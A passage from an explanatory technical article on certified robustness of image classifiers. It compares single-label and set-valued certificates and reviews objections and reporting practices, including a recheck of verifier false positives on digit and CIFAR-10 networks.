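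Another test of the method used photographs of skin lesions and weighted labelling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. The certified share was 34.4%, compared with 21.1% for the best standard method. But the network recognized only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack, so a doctor could not rely on it to rule out cancer.

The alternatives compare as follows. Guarantees based on random noise also have a small probability of error.

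| Method | Output | Guarantee | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | One label or ⊥ | An attack can't change the label | Each certified image |
| Relaxed top-K certificate | Up to K labels or ⊥ | An attack can't change the set | Each certified image |
| Inflated argmax with bagging | One or more labels | Removing a training example rarely gives a disjoint set | Each image, averaged over the examples removed |
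| Robust conformal prediction | Any number of labels | The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, even under attack | The average over images |
| Cost-sensitive certificate | One label or ⊥ | An attack can't cause a costly mistake | Each certified image, if the costly labels are known |

### Objections to certified sets

Label retention and winner containment always hold when the set contains every label, so a large enough k makes these claims empty. Soloff and colleagues object that a fixed choice such as k = 5 is somewhat arbitrary, since it gives easy images as many labels as hard ones. Relaxed top-K robustness partly addresses this, because the certifier can return a smaller set for an easy image. But a small set can still be useless, as in the lorry planner's two-label case, and a large one can be useful if all its labels lead to the same action.

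Certified accuracies for different values of k also can't be compared, because a larger set has more chances to contain the true label. Suppose one network certifies the correct label alone for 75 of 100 images. Another certifies a set containing the true label for 90 images, but 40 of those sets contain both highway and river. The lorry planner can use at most 50 of the second network's answers, so the first network is better for the planner. The survey may be able to use all 90, so comparing the networks requires a particular table of actions. Without one, researchers can report separately how often the correct label appears alone, as Soloff and colleagues do, or give less credit for larger sets.

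A certified set can be robust and still omit the true label. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.06% of images, but its certified accuracy was 56.08%. On the usual definitions, this means the network gave about 14% of images a wrong label that no attack of the permitted size could change. The Tiny-ImageNet results from 2021 showed that the same can happen with sets. A user who needs the true label must also check accuracy on test images, or use robust conformal prediction and accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

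Single-label robustness faces a different objection, which favours sets. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argues that an expert would not consider some of the violations verifiers report to be errors. One of its examples is a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6. If a slight change makes the network switch to 6, a verifier reports a violation, although either label is reasonable.

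To estimate how often this happens, they used groups of other neural networks in place of an expert and accepted any label that about 30% of them chose. They report that 6.9% of the violations found for handwritten digits and 1.95% of those for CIFAR-10 were acceptable. These figures match the first network and radius in each of their tables. Across all the networks and radii, the rates are about 5.7% and 3.4%.

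They also checked the results for those first two networks by hand. They counted 79 of 695 violations for digits as acceptable, which is about 11%, although they report 12.86%. For CIFAR-10, they counted 35 of 615, or just under 6%. So the objection is sound, but most of the violations were real errors.

Afzal and colleagues then used the verifier to check only whether the winner stays among the labels accepted for the original image (winner containment). For the first digit network, the number of verified images rose from 294 to 307 out of 993 at the smaller radius, and from 96 to 103 at the larger one. The gain is small, probably because the group accepted only one label for most digits, which leaves the claim almost unchanged.

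### What to report about certified sets

These objections suggest that researchers should publish four things in addition to the radius and the exact claim they certify. This list is a proposal, not an existing standard.

- Set size: how many certified sets contain one label, two labels and so on. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the sets have two labels, or that a few have twenty.
- Rejection rate: how often the certifier returns ⊥ on unaltered images and, if possible, how often an attacker can force it to.
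- True-label coverage: how often a certified set contains the true label, given separately for each set size and each true label. An overall figure can hide poor results for rivers behind good ones for highways.
- Labels grouped: which labels appear together, and how often.

The last of these lets users compare the sets with their own tables of actions. A network that often puts highway and river in the same set may suit the farmland survey, but the lorry planner would need to know about this pairing before relying on the network.
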